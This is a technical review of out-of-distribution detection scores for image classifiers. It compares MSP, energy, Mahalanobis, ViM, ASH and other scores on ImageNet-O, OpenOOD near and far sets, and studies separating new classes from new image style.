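The novel images in ImageNet-O were chosen because a ResNet-50 gave them high-confidence predictions, whether or not their classes were related in meaning to a known class. They include T-Rexes, but only 16 of the 200 known classes are animals, and most are objects such as abacus, mousetrap and waffle iron. The novel classes also include photosphere (the visible surface of the sun) and verdigris (the green film on old copper). ImageNet-O is therefore a near set mainly in difficulty and image style, and only some of its images are near in the way a T-Rex is near a triceratops.

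### The guessing level

The original results are AUPRs with novel images as the positive group. ImageNet-1K has 50 validation images per class, so 200 classes supply 10,000 known images, and guessing gives

2,000 / (2,000 + 10,000) = 16.67%

The worst possible AUPR is about 8.8%. A detector that ranks everything backwards flags all 10,000 known images before the first novel one, so its precision when it reaches the *k*-th novel image is *k* / (10,000 + *k*). Its AUPR is the average of these precisions for *k* from 1 to 2,000, which is very close to 1 − 5 ln 1.2.

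An AUPR near 16.67% also doesn't imply an AUROC near 50%, because AUPR depends heavily on the first images flagged. A detector could flag 160 of the novel images before anything else and rank the other 1,840 as more familiar than every known image. Its AUPR would be 16.8%, just above guessing, but its AUROC would be 8%.

### Results with MSP and its early rivals

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, in *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, list MSP results for 25 standard networks, ranging from 15.2% to 24.8%. These are some of them:

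| Network | AUPR on ImageNet-O |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 15.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 16.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.2% |
| *Guessing* | *16.7%* |
| ResNet-152 | 18.0% |
| Res2Net-152 | 23.9% |
| DeiT-base | 24.8% |

Larger networks generally did better than smaller ones of the same type, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer, did best. Wang and colleagues later measured an AUROC of 63.7% for MSP on a DeiT-base, though they treated all 1,000 classes as known. So even the best of these results is only modestly better than guessing.

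Across more than ten networks, Hendrycks and colleagues found that the maximum logit did slightly worse than MSP. DenseNet-121's result fell from 16.1% to 15.8%, while a large ResNeXt's rose from 20.5% to 20.6%. This was surprising, because the maximum logit had beaten MSP on every measure when Hendrycks and colleagues proposed it, using a ResNet-50 and novel images that hadn't been filtered this way. A ResNet with an extra branch that learns to estimate its own confidence reached only 14.3%. Training a ResNet-50 to predict image rotations as a side task, which had helped with near classes in other tests, left its result at 16.2%.

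Changing the training images also made little difference. A ResNet-50 trained to recognise scenes and then the ImageNet-1K classes reached 14.9%. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised the figure to 21.9%, but that dataset overlaps with ImageNet-O.

The team left out two well-known methods, ODIN and Outlier Exposure. ODIN adjusts both the softmax and the image, and it needs settings that its users had tuned on novel images. Outlier Exposure trains the classifier on extra novel images, and its inventors hadn't gotten it to work on full-size ImageNet photographs.

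### A wider comparison in 2022

Srivastava, Jain and Thigle (2022), in *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O*, tested ODIN, which divides the logits by a large "temperature" before the softmax and alters each image slightly to raise its top probability. They tried several temperatures and sizes of alteration on each network. The best AUROC was 82.2%, with a ResNet-152. The best AUPR was 60.3%, with VGG-16, compared with 16.6% for MSP on the same network in the original results.

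Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the settings this way assumes access to novel images, which a deployed detector wouldn't have. Wang and colleagues got ODIN AUROCs of only 53% to 63% on four networks trained without ImageNet-21K. The networks differ, so tuning may not account for the whole gap, but the 82.2% is weak evidence for ODIN until someone reproduces it with settings fixed in advance.

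In their other two experiments, they saved computing time by using TinyImageNet, a collection of small images, instead of ImageNet-1K for the known classes. To test the energy score, they fine-tuned a network on TinyImageNet and trained it to give some ImageNet-O images scores that marked them as unfamiliar. Even with this extra training, the AUROC was 70.4%.

They also tried normalizing flows, which model how likely an image is without classifying it. The basic version reached about 78%, and two attempts to improve it lowered the figure to 74% and 70%. Flows tend to learn how neighbouring pixels relate, so the 78% may mostly reflect differences in sharpness rather than novel classes. Small TinyImageNet pictures and larger ImageNet-O photographs could differ in sharpness even after resizing.

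Srivastava and colleagues left out Mahalanobis because it required processing the entire ImageNet training set. Wang and colleagues avoided this in the same year by estimating the class means and covariance from 200,000 training images. Scoring was still slow, taking about 244 seconds for the 2,000 ImageNet-O images, compared with 0.18 seconds for ViM. The omission mattered because Mahalanobis was one of the better scores on ImageNet-O.

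### How selection lowers a score

The images were selected because MSP failed on them with a particular ResNet-50, so testing MSP on that same network would be circular. The 16.2% in the table comes from a new ResNet-50 that the team trained, and the other networks weren't used in the selection either. The results therefore show that the failure carries over to networks other than the one used to choose the images.

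For example, suppose a detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for known and novel images, with the known ones averaging 1.5 standard deviations higher. Its AUROC is 86%. Keeping only the 5% of novel images with the highest scores lowers the AUROC to 30%.

A second detector that was equally good before the selection will also do worse on these images. Its performance will drop more if its scores for novel images closely follow the first detector's.

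| Correlation with the selecting score | AUROC before selection | AUROC after selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 86% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 64% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 78% |
| 0.0 | 86% | 86% |

On this model, a failure that carries over from one network to another means that their scores are correlated, so they tend to be overconfident about the same novel images. Hendrycks, Zhao and their co-authors describe this as a shared weakness and suggest some causes from a companion set, ImageNet-A, which contains difficult images of known classes. Networks mistook thin radiating lines for harvestmen (long-legged relatives of spiders) and relied heavily on color, texture and background. Networks trained on the same pictures could easily learn to rely on the same cues.

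A poor result on ImageNet-O doesn't prove a shared weakness, though. AlexNet is a weak classifier and might do almost as badly on unfiltered ImageNet-22K images. The cleanest check would be to test each network on novel images from the same classes, chosen without the confidence filter.

OpenImage-O is a rough substitute. Wang and colleagues drew its 17,632 photographs from a large general collection, and human labellers removed those that showed known classes. On four networks trained only on ImageNet-1K, MSP had an AUROC of 84% to 85% on OpenImage-O but only 56% to 64% on ImageNet-O. The two sets also differ in subject matter, but a drop of at least 20 points on every network is hard to explain unless the effect of ImageNet-O's selection partly carries over to these networks.

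### Did the selection favor feature-based scores?

The images were selected using MSP, so on any one network the selection should lower detection performance most for MSP, somewhat less for related logit-based scores, and least for feature-based scores. Feature-based scores could then do best on ImageNet-O even if they were no better than the others at detecting novel images in general.

The table gives AUROCs on ImageNet-O, then on OpenImage-O. The ResNet-50 results come from *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) and the rest from Wang and colleagues. ResNet-50d is a slightly modified ResNet-50, and RepVGG, like BiT, is a convolutional network.

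| Backbone | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.7 / 85.0 | 42.0 / 89.2 | 74.3 / 70.7 | 70.9 / 89.6 |
| ResNet-50d | 56.1 / 84.5 | 54.0 / 76.0 | 80.2 / 89.5 | 81.0 / 90.8 |
| BiT | 57.1 / 84.2 | 63.6 / 84.8 | 80.4 / 83.1 | 83.9 / 91.5 |
| RepVGG | 61.7 / 85.1 | 63.4 / 83.6 | 76.7 / 85.7 | 76.9 / 89.3 |
| DeiT-base | 63.7 / 84.0 | 60.6 / 74.5 | 76.0 / 89.0 | 75.3 / 89.1 |

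(Wang and colleagues print 95.30 for ViM with DeiT-base on ImageNet-O. Their average for that row only works out if the figure is 75.30, so the table uses that.)

On OpenImage-O, ViM beats MSP by 4 to 7 points on every backbone. On ImageNet-O, its lead ranges from 12 points on DeiT-base to 42 on ResNet-50, the architecture used to select the images. Similarly, the nearest-neighbour score on ResNet-50 beats MSP by 1 point on OpenImage-O (86.4% against 85.0%) and by 47 on ImageNet-O (75.4% against 28.7%).

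The MSP result on ResNet-50 is far below 50%, so the detector usually finds the novel image more familiar than the known one. Its FPR@95 is 100.0%, so it would accept practically all of ImageNet-O. That would make sense if these were the same trained weights that Hendrycks and Zhao's team used to select the images, or something very close to them. The maximum logit and energy also had an FPR@95 of 100.0%. (The AUPR for MSP in the same results is 94.3%, which looks excellent next to 16.2%. But it counts known images as positive, and guessing would give about 96% with the full ImageNet-1K validation set on the known side.)

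Wang and colleagues instead attribute the lead of feature-based scores to information lost between features and logits, which ViM was designed to recover. Their best evidence comes from Textures, a set of texture photographs that were not selected by classifier confidence. On this set, BiT reached 97.3% with Mahalanobis but only 79.8% with MSP and 81.1% with energy. Feature-based scores can therefore have a large lead without adversarial selection.

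Comparing ResNet-50 with ResNet-50d helps to separate the two explanations. On Textures, ViM leads MSP by 15 points on ResNet-50 and 13 on ResNet-50d. On ImageNet-O, the leads are 42 and 25 points, whereas lost information alone should have produced similar leads on the two networks. Selection explains the difference well, since it should hurt MSP most on the network used to select the images. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two networks were trained differently and the numbers come from different papers.

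The selection very probably put logit-based scores at a disadvantage, by an amount that depends on the backbone. The cause of the 12-point lead on DeiT-base is less clear, since both carry-over and lost information could contribute. A direct test would be to build a second set from the novel images that Mahalanobis, applied to a ResNet-50, scores as most in-distribution. If MSP then did better than Mahalanobis, most of the ranking on ImageNet-O would be due to the selection.

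Feature-based scores weren't good on ImageNet-O in absolute terms either. On the ResNet-50, the FPR@95 was 77% with Mahalanobis and 85% with the nearest-neighbour score.

### Known objects among the novel images

Some ImageNet-22K classes overlap with the 200 known ones. For example, pickle overlaps with cucumber, and "analytical balance" with "scale". A classifier can therefore be confident about a supposedly novel image because its prediction is correct. The confidence filter tends to keep such images, so the students had to identify them by eye.

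Bitterwolf and colleagues found an object from one of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes in 20.2% of the ImageNet-O images they checked. A perfect detector that treated these like other images of known classes would have an AUROC of about 90% on ImageNet-O rather than 100%.

These images can also make a better classifier look worse. In one example from the popular test sets, a vision transformer recognised oranges in the background of a picture of a flying fox, a kind of bat, and was confident enough to accept the image, which the test counted as an error. A ResNet-50 classified the same image as a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was below the threshold, so the test counted the image as correctly rejected.

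Still, mislabelled images can't account for most of the poor results. MSP on ResNet-50d has an AUROC of 56.1%. In the worst case, every image with a known object scored above every truly known image. The remaining 79.8% of the set would then have an AUROC of 56.1 / 0.798, or about 70%, which is far below the 84.5% on OpenImage-O.

ImageNet-O nevertheless became a standard test. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) included it in an ImageNet benchmark, alongside OpenImage-O and two sets of plant and animal photographs. Zhang and colleagues left it out of OpenOOD version 1.5 the following year.

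### How often such images occur

Adversarial selection efficiently finds weaknesses that many networks share, because it skips the images they already handle, but it can't measure how common those weaknesses are. The selection can be severe. For ImageNet-A, the team downloaded 81,413 dragonfly photographs, of which 8,925 fooled the ResNet-50 filter. After limiting how often any one confusion could appear, they had 1,452 left and chose 80 by hand. That is about one photograph in a thousand, although they say they could have selected hundreds more. ImageNet-O used a different filter, so its ratio could be higher or lower.

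Predicting a detector's error rate on novel images requires knowing what proportion of them are as hard as those in ImageNet-O. Suppose a detector accepts all of these hard images and half of the others. If 1% of novel images are that hard, it will accept 50.5% of all novel images. If half are that hard, it will accept 75%. ImageNet-O can help estimate the error rate on hard images, but estimating their proportion requires novel images that nobody chose for their difficulty.

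## Score comparisons on ordinary classifiers

ImageNet-O can't rank scores fairly because its images were selected using one of them, MSP. OpenOOD v1.5 ranks them more fairly. It compares scores on a single standard classifier, and the novel classes in its largest near set, SSB-hard, were chosen by their position in WordNet, not by whether they fool a network. Few scores beat MSP on the benchmark's near sets, and none beats it by much.

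### One classifier, five sets of novel images

Zhang and colleagues compared scores on the same publicly available ResNet-50, which was trained on ImageNet-1K and correctly labels 76.2% of test images from known classes. The near sets are SSB-hard and NINCO. The far sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. The results below are each score's AUROC, averaged separately over the near sets and the far sets.

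Some scores have a setting to choose, such as *k* in kNN or the cap in ReAct. Several earlier papers chose theirs on the test images, which makes the results look better than they are. Zhang and colleagues instead chose settings using 5,000 known images and 1,763 OpenImage-O images that they kept out of the test. OpenImage-O is a far set, so the chosen settings suit far images. These scores might do somewhat better on near classes if tuned for those classes.

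| Score | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | Near, against MSP | Far, against MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 | 85.2 | | |
| Energy | 75.9 | 89.5 | −0.1 | +4.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4 | 74.3 | −20.6 | −11.0 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77.0 | 86.4 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| kNN | 71.1 | 90.2 | −4.9 | +5.0 |
| ViM | 72.1 | 92.7 | −3.9 | +7.5 |
| ReAct | 77.4 | 93.7 | +1.4 | +8.4 |
| ASH | 78.2 | 95.7 | +2.2 | +10.5 |

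Switching from MSP to ASH cuts the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 14.8% to 4.3% on far images, but only from 24.0% to 21.8% on near images. The full comparison has 18 alternatives to MSP that work on this unmodified classifier. Fourteen beat MSP on the far sets, but only six do on the near sets.

Part of this contrast comes from how Zhang and colleagues grouped the test sets, because they put a set in the near group when detectors did badly on it. The grouping doesn't explain why kNN and ViM score well above MSP on far sets but well below it on near sets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress on near classes has been slower because researchers have mostly designed and tested their scores on far sets.

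Plain Mahalanobis performs close to chance on the near sets, and a version that combines several layers of the network does even worse, at 49.7%. Relative Mahalanobis uses the same class means and covariance but reaches 77.0%, so the features contain information about near classes that the plain distance doesn't capture, much as Ren and colleagues argued from CIFAR. Temperature scaling, a far simpler change that divides all logits by one constant before the softmax, does equally well, at 77.1%.

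The ResNet-50 results come from a single trained network, so they have no error bars. Zhang and colleagues trained three networks on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset. Across the three, the standard deviation of the near AUROC was below 0.3 points for most scores but 1.0 for ReAct. A lead of one or two points on the ResNet-50 could therefore be partly due to chance.

### SSB-hard and NINCO separately

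An average over two test sets can hide large differences between them. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) lists the ResNet-50 results for each set. These are the AUROCs on both near sets and two of the far sets.

| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.1 | 80.0 | 88.4 | 82.4 |
| Energy | 72.1 | 79.7 | 90.6 | 88.7 |
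| Mahalanobis | 48.5 | 62.4 | 63.7 | 89.8 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 71.8 | 82.2 | 87.2 | 86.1 |
| kNN | 62.6 | 79.6 | 86.4 | 97.1 |
| ViM | 65.5 | 78.6 | 89.6 | 98.0 |
| ReAct | 73.0 | 81.7 | 96.3 | 92.8 |
| ASH | 72.9 | 83.5 | 97.1 | 96.9 |

On SSB-hard, five of the eight scores, including MSP, are within 1.3 points of one another. kNN trails MSP by almost 10 points on SSB-hard but matches it on NINCO, so kNN's low near-OOD average is due to its low result on SSB-hard.

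The feature-based scores' strong results on far out-of-distribution images also come mostly from one dataset, Textures. kNN leads MSP by 15 points there but trails it by 2 on iNaturalist. Mahalanobis does well on Textures and badly on everything else. These scores are good at detecting images that show no object, but that helps little in telling apart similar classes, such as T-Rex and triceratops.

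MSP beats Mahalanobis by 24 points on SSB-hard but loses to it by 46 on ImageNet-O, both with a ResNet-50. This reversal is further evidence that the way ImageNet-O was built put MSP at a disadvantage, and that the ranking of scores on it doesn't hold for near classes in general.

SSB-hard's images come from ImageNet-21K, and test sets drawn from that source often contain objects from the training classes. At the highest rate of such images that Bitterwolf and colleagues found, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 74%. Some of the gap between SSB-hard and the hand-checked NINCO could therefore come from mislabelled images.

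Even the best of these detectors would be hard to use. To catch 95% of the novel images, ASH has to reject 74% of the known images on SSB-hard and 53% on NINCO, and MSP has to reject 74% and 57%.

### The ranking on smaller class lists

Zhang and colleagues computed the same scores for ResNet-18 networks trained on three smaller sets of classes, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. The near sets for each CIFAR classifier are the other CIFAR dataset and TinyImageNet. ImageNet-200 uses the same near sets as ImageNet-1K.

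| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, near | ImageNet-200, near |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 80.3 | 83.3 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 80.9 | 82.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 58.7 | 61.9 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 80.2 | 82.6 |
| kNN | 90.6 | 80.2 | 81.6 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 75.0 | 78.7 |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 80.8 | 81.9 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.2 | 82.4 |

kNN is the best of these scores on CIFAR-10, and ASH, the leader on ImageNet-1K, is the worst by 9 points. On ImageNet-200, none of the seven alternatives beats MSP. The novel images there are the same ones as for ImageNet-1K, so the change in ranking must come from the known classes or the network.

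Every other score in the table beats plain Mahalanobis in all three columns, except ASH, which doesn't beat it on CIFAR-10. Relative Mahalanobis beats plain Mahalanobis by about 6 points on CIFAR-10 and by more than 20 in each of the other two columns, including ImageNet-1K.

### The same scores on other networks

How the classifier was trained can matter more than the choice of score. Zhang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of each training image. Training with AugMix raised ASH on the near sets from 78.2% to 82.2%, the highest near result in their comparison. This 4-point gain is almost twice ASH's lead over MSP on the original network. MSP gained only 1.5 points from AugMix, so the gap between the two scores widened.

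Zhang and colleagues also tried two transformers trained on ImageNet-1K, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. Both label about 81% of known images correctly, against 76% for the ResNet-50. They expected the transformers to detect unseen classes better, because better classifiers often do, but found no noticeable improvement. ReAct and ASH, the two best scores on the ResNet-50, did much worse on the transformers, while relative Mahalanobis did much better. Zhang and colleagues suspect that researchers built most scores around convolutional networks.

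That can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking also changes between convolutional networks. Park and colleagues tested four more such networks on ImageNet-1K, averaging over all five test sets. On ResNeXt, ASH had the highest AUROC of the 11 existing scores they tried, at 88.9%. On RegNet, with the same test images, it had the lowest, at 78.2%, and energy had the highest, at 92.8%. Plain Mahalanobis got 65.9% on ResNeXt and 88.3% on RegNet. These averages lean toward far images, so they don't rank the scores for near classes.

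### Newer scores on the same near sets

Park and colleagues propose a new score, FOLD, based on how sharply the energy score curves as the features change. The curvature has a simple form. If **w**ᵢ is the last-layer weight vector of class *i*, and **w̄** is the average of these vectors weighted by the predicted probabilities, then summing the curvature over all feature directions gives

Σᵢ *pᵢ* ‖**w**ᵢ − **w̄**‖²

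A high value marks an image as novel. The value is high when the classifier splits its probability between classes with very different weights, such as a dog and a boat, and lower when the split is between two similar breeds of dog. MSP penalises both kinds of split equally. But if the classifier gives almost all the probability to one class, the value is close to zero, so a T-Rex classified as a triceratops with high confidence is not marked as novel.

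FOLD also shrinks long feature vectors before computing the probabilities, dividing **h** by ‖**h**‖ raised to a power α between 0 and 1. The best α was near 1 on CIFAR-10 but about 0.2 on ImageNet. On ImageNet-200, full rescaling (α = 1) lowered the ordinary energy score's AUROC, averaged over near and far sets, from 87.5% to 64.9%. So much of the energy score's ability to detect out-of-distribution images on ImageNet-200 comes from the length of the feature vector.

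On the ResNet-50, FOLD averages 78.4% on the two near sets, compared with 78.2% for ASH. Combining FOLD with ReAct raises its average to 79.0%. Park and colleagues chose FOLD's α using novel images, the held-out ones from OpenImage-O. A second version chooses α from known images alone, by deleting the correct class's logit to imitate a novel image. It averages 76.6%, about half a point above MSP.

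Both versions score below the best published result. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) cites near-OOD AUROCs of up to 81.4% from earlier ImageNet work. The 81.4% figure comes from the paper that introduced SCALE, a method related to ASH.

SCALE helps much less on a transformer. In *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, Dai, Chen and Yu (2026) compared recent scores on a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-1K, after retraining its last layer. These AUROCs aren't comparable with the ResNet-50 ones. The last column averages the three far sets.

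| Score on ViT-B/16 | SSB-hard | NINCO | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 67.3 | 79.2 | 87.8 |
| Maximum logit | 67.8 | 79.9 | 88.2 |
| SCALE | 67.8 | 79.8 | 88.8 |
| fDBD | 64.3 | 79.2 | 92.1 |
| CoRP | 60.1 | 72.6 | 92.5 |
| OODD | 72.1 | 77.1 | 90.1 |
| OCO | 73.2 | 81.8 | 91.7 |

fDBD uses the distance from an image's features to the classifier's decision boundaries. CoRP transforms the features and looks for patterns that are unusual for known images. Both gain more than 4 points over energy on the far sets and lose ground on SSB-hard, just as kNN and ViM did on the ResNet-50.

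Only OODD and OCO show a clear gain on SSB-hard, and both use more than the trained classifier. OODD collects the features of suspicious images during the test and compares later images with them, so it has examples of the novel classes, which no score in the earlier tables has. A detector that processes one image at a time, or encounters each novel class only once, would benefit less.

Dai and colleagues' method, OCO, adds a trained module that divides an image into six parts and predicts a class for each. OCO then checks whether that combination of classes occurred in the training images, and scores familiar and unfamiliar combinations differently. In their test on ImageNet-200, 68% of the iNaturalist images produced a combination never seen in training. Images from SSB-hard more often produced familiar combinations, because their parts look like parts of known objects.

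OCO's extra training improves detection more than its new score does, so its lead over energy does not measure the effect of the score alone. With the ordinary score, adding a loss that makes the module reconstruct the image's features raised the average AUROC on ImageNet-200 from 90.8% to 92.8%. Switching to the co-occurrence score then raised it to 93.7%. Without the reconstruction loss, switching to the co-occurrence score lowered the average from 90.8% to 89.4%.

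The ranking of the top two scores also depends on the network. With DINOv2, a transformer pretrained without labels on a much larger image collection, OODD reached 76.2% and OCO reached 72.1% on SSB-hard.

### Apple leaves and food sorting

All of these tests use general photographs of objects. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 to classify apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. Its balanced accuracy was 93%. The near test set was 8,189 photographs of flowers. MSP had an AUROC of 41.5% and energy 40.4%, so both tended to rank flowers as more familiar than apple leaves.

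Resemblance is probably not the main reason, because MSP also got only 48.2% on photographs of cars. The classifier seems to give confident answers to most things that aren't leaves. When Shah replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each disease, the AUROC on flowers rose to 79.4% without any novel training images. Fine-tuning the network to give low energy scores to 1,600 ImageNet-O images raised it to 95.2%. Shah didn't test feature-based scores, so the study doesn't show whether they would have avoided the problem. As in OpenOOD, replacing MSP with energy on a fixed network did little for near classes.

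The food-sorting study did test feature-based scores, and they performed best. Krumpl and colleagues photographed objects falling through an industrial sorting machine, always against the same blue background. They collected 3.1 million images of 444 classes and trained two small networks, a ResNet-18 and a compact transformer, on four tasks, which range from classifying 7 kinds of almond product to classifying 324 kinds of food. For each task, the near classes are all the other foods. For the almond task, these include blanched peanuts, which look like almonds, but also rice and pasta, so many of the near classes resemble the training classes only loosely.

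The table shows their near AUROCs, averaged over networks and tasks, next to the OpenOOD results for the ImageNet ResNet-50. Gram measures how strongly channels in many layers activate together and compares the result with that for training images.

| Score | Food sorting, near | ImageNet-1K, near |
|---|---|---|
| Gram | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| ViM | 85.5 | 72.1 |
| kNN | 84.3 | 71.1 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 83.0 | 77.0 |
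| Mahalanobis | 82.3 | 55.4 |
| ReAct | 81.0 | 77.4 |
| MSP | 79.9 | 76.0 |
| ASH (better of two variants) | 78.9 | 78.2 |
| Energy | 77.6 | 75.9 |

The order is nearly the reverse of the one on ImageNet. Gram goes from poor to best, ASH drops below MSP, and plain Mahalanobis is almost as good as the relative version.

Krumpl and colleagues also set the threshold to accept 99% of known images, because a food producer usually can't afford to throw away 5% of good product. At that threshold, even Gram accepted 55% of the near novel images on average, which is too many for this use.

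They attribute the reversal to the images. Each class varies little and the background never changes, so known images form tidy clusters in feature space, which makes distances there informative. ImageNet classes are much messier, and researchers developed scores like ASH on ImageNet. This explanation is plausible, and an analysis of the feature spaces supports it. But the two studies also differ in the networks, the number of classes and the kind of novel object, and any of these could change the ranking, as the RegNet and CIFAR results show.

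Each table in these comparisons shows which score did best for a given network, set of known classes and set of test images, which is useful to someone with a similar classifier. It doesn't show why that score did best, because several things change at once from one table to the next. To test whether tidy clusters explain the lead of ViM and kNN, one could photograph the same foods against varied backgrounds, retrain the same networks, and see whether the lead disappears.

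## Experiments that separate new classes from new image style

When the images of unseen classes in a test come from a different collection than the known images, they often differ in style as well as class. A detector can then do well by responding to style alone. Suppose we tested a triceratops classifier on sketches of T-Rexes, and none of the triceratops images were sketches. Rejecting every sketch would give a perfect result, even if the detector couldn't tell the two animals apart. Several studies avoid this problem by changing only the class or only the style.

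### New classes from the same source

Yang and colleagues took the novel images for ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet-21K, which was collected by the same process as ImageNet-1K. They removed every class above or below a known class in the WordNet tree, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They considered only the remaining classes that share a direct parent with a known class, as coffee makers do with microwaves. They then spent about 20 hours comparing classes by eye and dropped pairs that people confuse, such as viola and violin. The final dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

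ImageNet-OOD also excludes all living things, such as T-Rexes and fur seals, because WordNet sorts them inconsistently. For example, the "herbivore" class contains pictures of cattle, a known class, but WordNet's hierarchy doesn't connect the two. The results therefore apply to non-living classes such as fried eggs and capacitors.

For known classes in a new style, the study used ImageNet-R (art, toys, origami and other renditions of 200 known classes), ImageNet-Sketch (sketches of all 1,000) and ImageNet-C (photographs with added blur, noise and similar damage). It ran nine scores on 13 convolutional networks and averaged the AUROCs. In the first two columns below, the known images are ordinary ImageNet-1K photographs. In the last two, the known images are renditions or sketches, and the novel images are ImageNet-OOD photographs.

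| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | Renditions against ImageNet-OOD | Sketches against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Maximum cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 36.3 | 38.0 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 | 41.8 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 35.0 | 36.9 |
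| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 | 30.7 |
| kNN | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 | 26.3 |

(Maximum cosine is the maximum logit with the lengths of the feature and weight vectors removed.)

ASH leads MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, which comes from outside ImageNet, but trails it slightly on ImageNet-OOD. ViM's 4.3-point lead over MSP on OpenImage-O also disappears on ImageNet-OOD, where no method beats MSP by more than 0.9 points. Every value in the last two columns is below 50%, so all the methods usually rate a known object in a new style as less familiar than a photograph of a novel object. MSP is the least affected. kNN rates the sketch of a known class as less familiar about 74% of the time.

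Style may not be the only reason the gains disappear. ImageNet-OOD consists of classes closely related to known ones, while the classes in OpenImage-O were not chosen for their resemblance to known ones, so ASH could have lost its lead because the classes became harder. Yang and colleagues looked at the images on which ViM and ASH disagreed most with MSP. They found that ViM tended to reject images resembling textures and that ASH tended to reject images resembling text. OpenImage-O seemed to have more of both kinds than ImageNet-OOD. This supports the style explanation, but the evidence comes from a small selection of images.

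ReAct's low results probably have another cause. Its setting came from the original ReAct paper and may not suit all 13 networks, since ReAct beat MSP on the ResNet-50 in OpenOOD v1.5.

### Style at equal resemblance

A drawing may differ more from the training photographs than an image of a coffee maker does. To account for this, Yang and colleagues measured how far each image was from its closest ImageNet-1K image, using features from a network not trained on ImageNet. They used this distance to split ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each, computed an AUROC for each group against ordinary photographs of known classes, and fitted a line through the results for each dataset.

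For energy, the 95% confidence interval for the line's intercept was 85.0% to 87.4% on renditions and 75.5% to 77.9% on new classes. The intervals for ViM and ReAct didn't overlap either, but those for MSP did. So the newer scores detected a new style more easily than a new class at similar distances. This result depends on how well the other network's features capture resemblance.

They also zoomed in on one photograph of an ostrich, a known class, and the classifier still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence. Before the zoom, the photograph scored higher than 99% of ImageNet-OOD images on all four scores they checked. Afterwards, it scored higher than 95% of those images with MSP, 84% with energy, 62% with ViM and 61% with ReAct. This is only one image, but its scores fell even though neither its class nor its predicted label had changed.

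Another test used ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network hasn't learned any classes, so a score that responds only to familiarity should give an AUROC near 50%. The scores gave about 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but they marked blurry images as novel and noisy ones as familiar. Simple image statistics can therefore shift these scores before any training. The ImageNet-OOD result also suggests that the dataset matches ImageNet-1K in such statistics, as intended.

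Sensitivity to style is a problem if the detector should find only new classes. The figures below are the shares of correctly classified known images that each detector rejected when its threshold was set to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD.

| Score | Ordinary photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18% | 42% |
| Energy | 19% | 61% |
| ViM | 22% | 69% |
| kNN | 58% | 83% |

Yang and colleagues tested no transformers, so these results may not carry over to them.

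### The same scores on each kind of shift

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, also test new classes and new styles separately, but they want the detector to flag known classes in a new style. They therefore count a high AUROC on ImageNet-R as a success, while Yang and colleagues consider it a fault to flag such images.

For new classes, they used an easy and a hard set from ImageNet-21K, and two sets of bird species held out from CUB, a collection of 200 species. The species in the hard bird set share many visual attributes with the known species, so they are close to the T-Rex case. These are the AUROCs for a ResNet-50, averaged over five runs.

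| Score | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | New ImageNet classes, easy | New ImageNet classes, hard | New birds, easy | New birds, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 64.6 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 75.0 | 88.1 | 79.4 |
| Maximum logit | 67.9 | 86.7 | 80.3 | 75.1 | 88.3 | 79.3 |
| Energy | 68.1 | 87.0 | 79.8 | 75.0 | 88.8 | 79.1 |
| ODIN | 63.7 | 85.6 | 74.6 | 75.3 | 86.2 | 73.9 |

In Wang, Vaze and Han's experiments, the advantage of maximum logit and energy over MSP is almost entirely in detecting new image style. Both scores lead MSP by more than 6 points on ImageNet-R, but on the hard new classes all three are within 0.4 points of one another, and MSP is slightly ahead on the birds. On small images the advantage extends somewhat to new classes, where maximum logit averaged 90.3% and MSP 88.9%. Wang, Vaze and Han conclude that maximum logit and energy perform best throughout, and they credit this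 to the scores' sensitivity to the length of the feature vector. Their large-scale comparison doesn't include Mahalanobis, kNN or ViM.

To see where in a network the differences appear, they also trained a small network on four CIFAR-10 classes and recorded its strongest activation at each of four stages. Images of the other six classes produced activations similar to those of known images in the early stages and differed only later. House-number photographs differed from the start, though their activations were closer to those of known images in the later stages. This fits the idea that early layers respond to edges and textures, which change with the source of the images, while only deeper layers respond differently to a new class from the same source.

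### Does a more accurate classifier detect new classes better?

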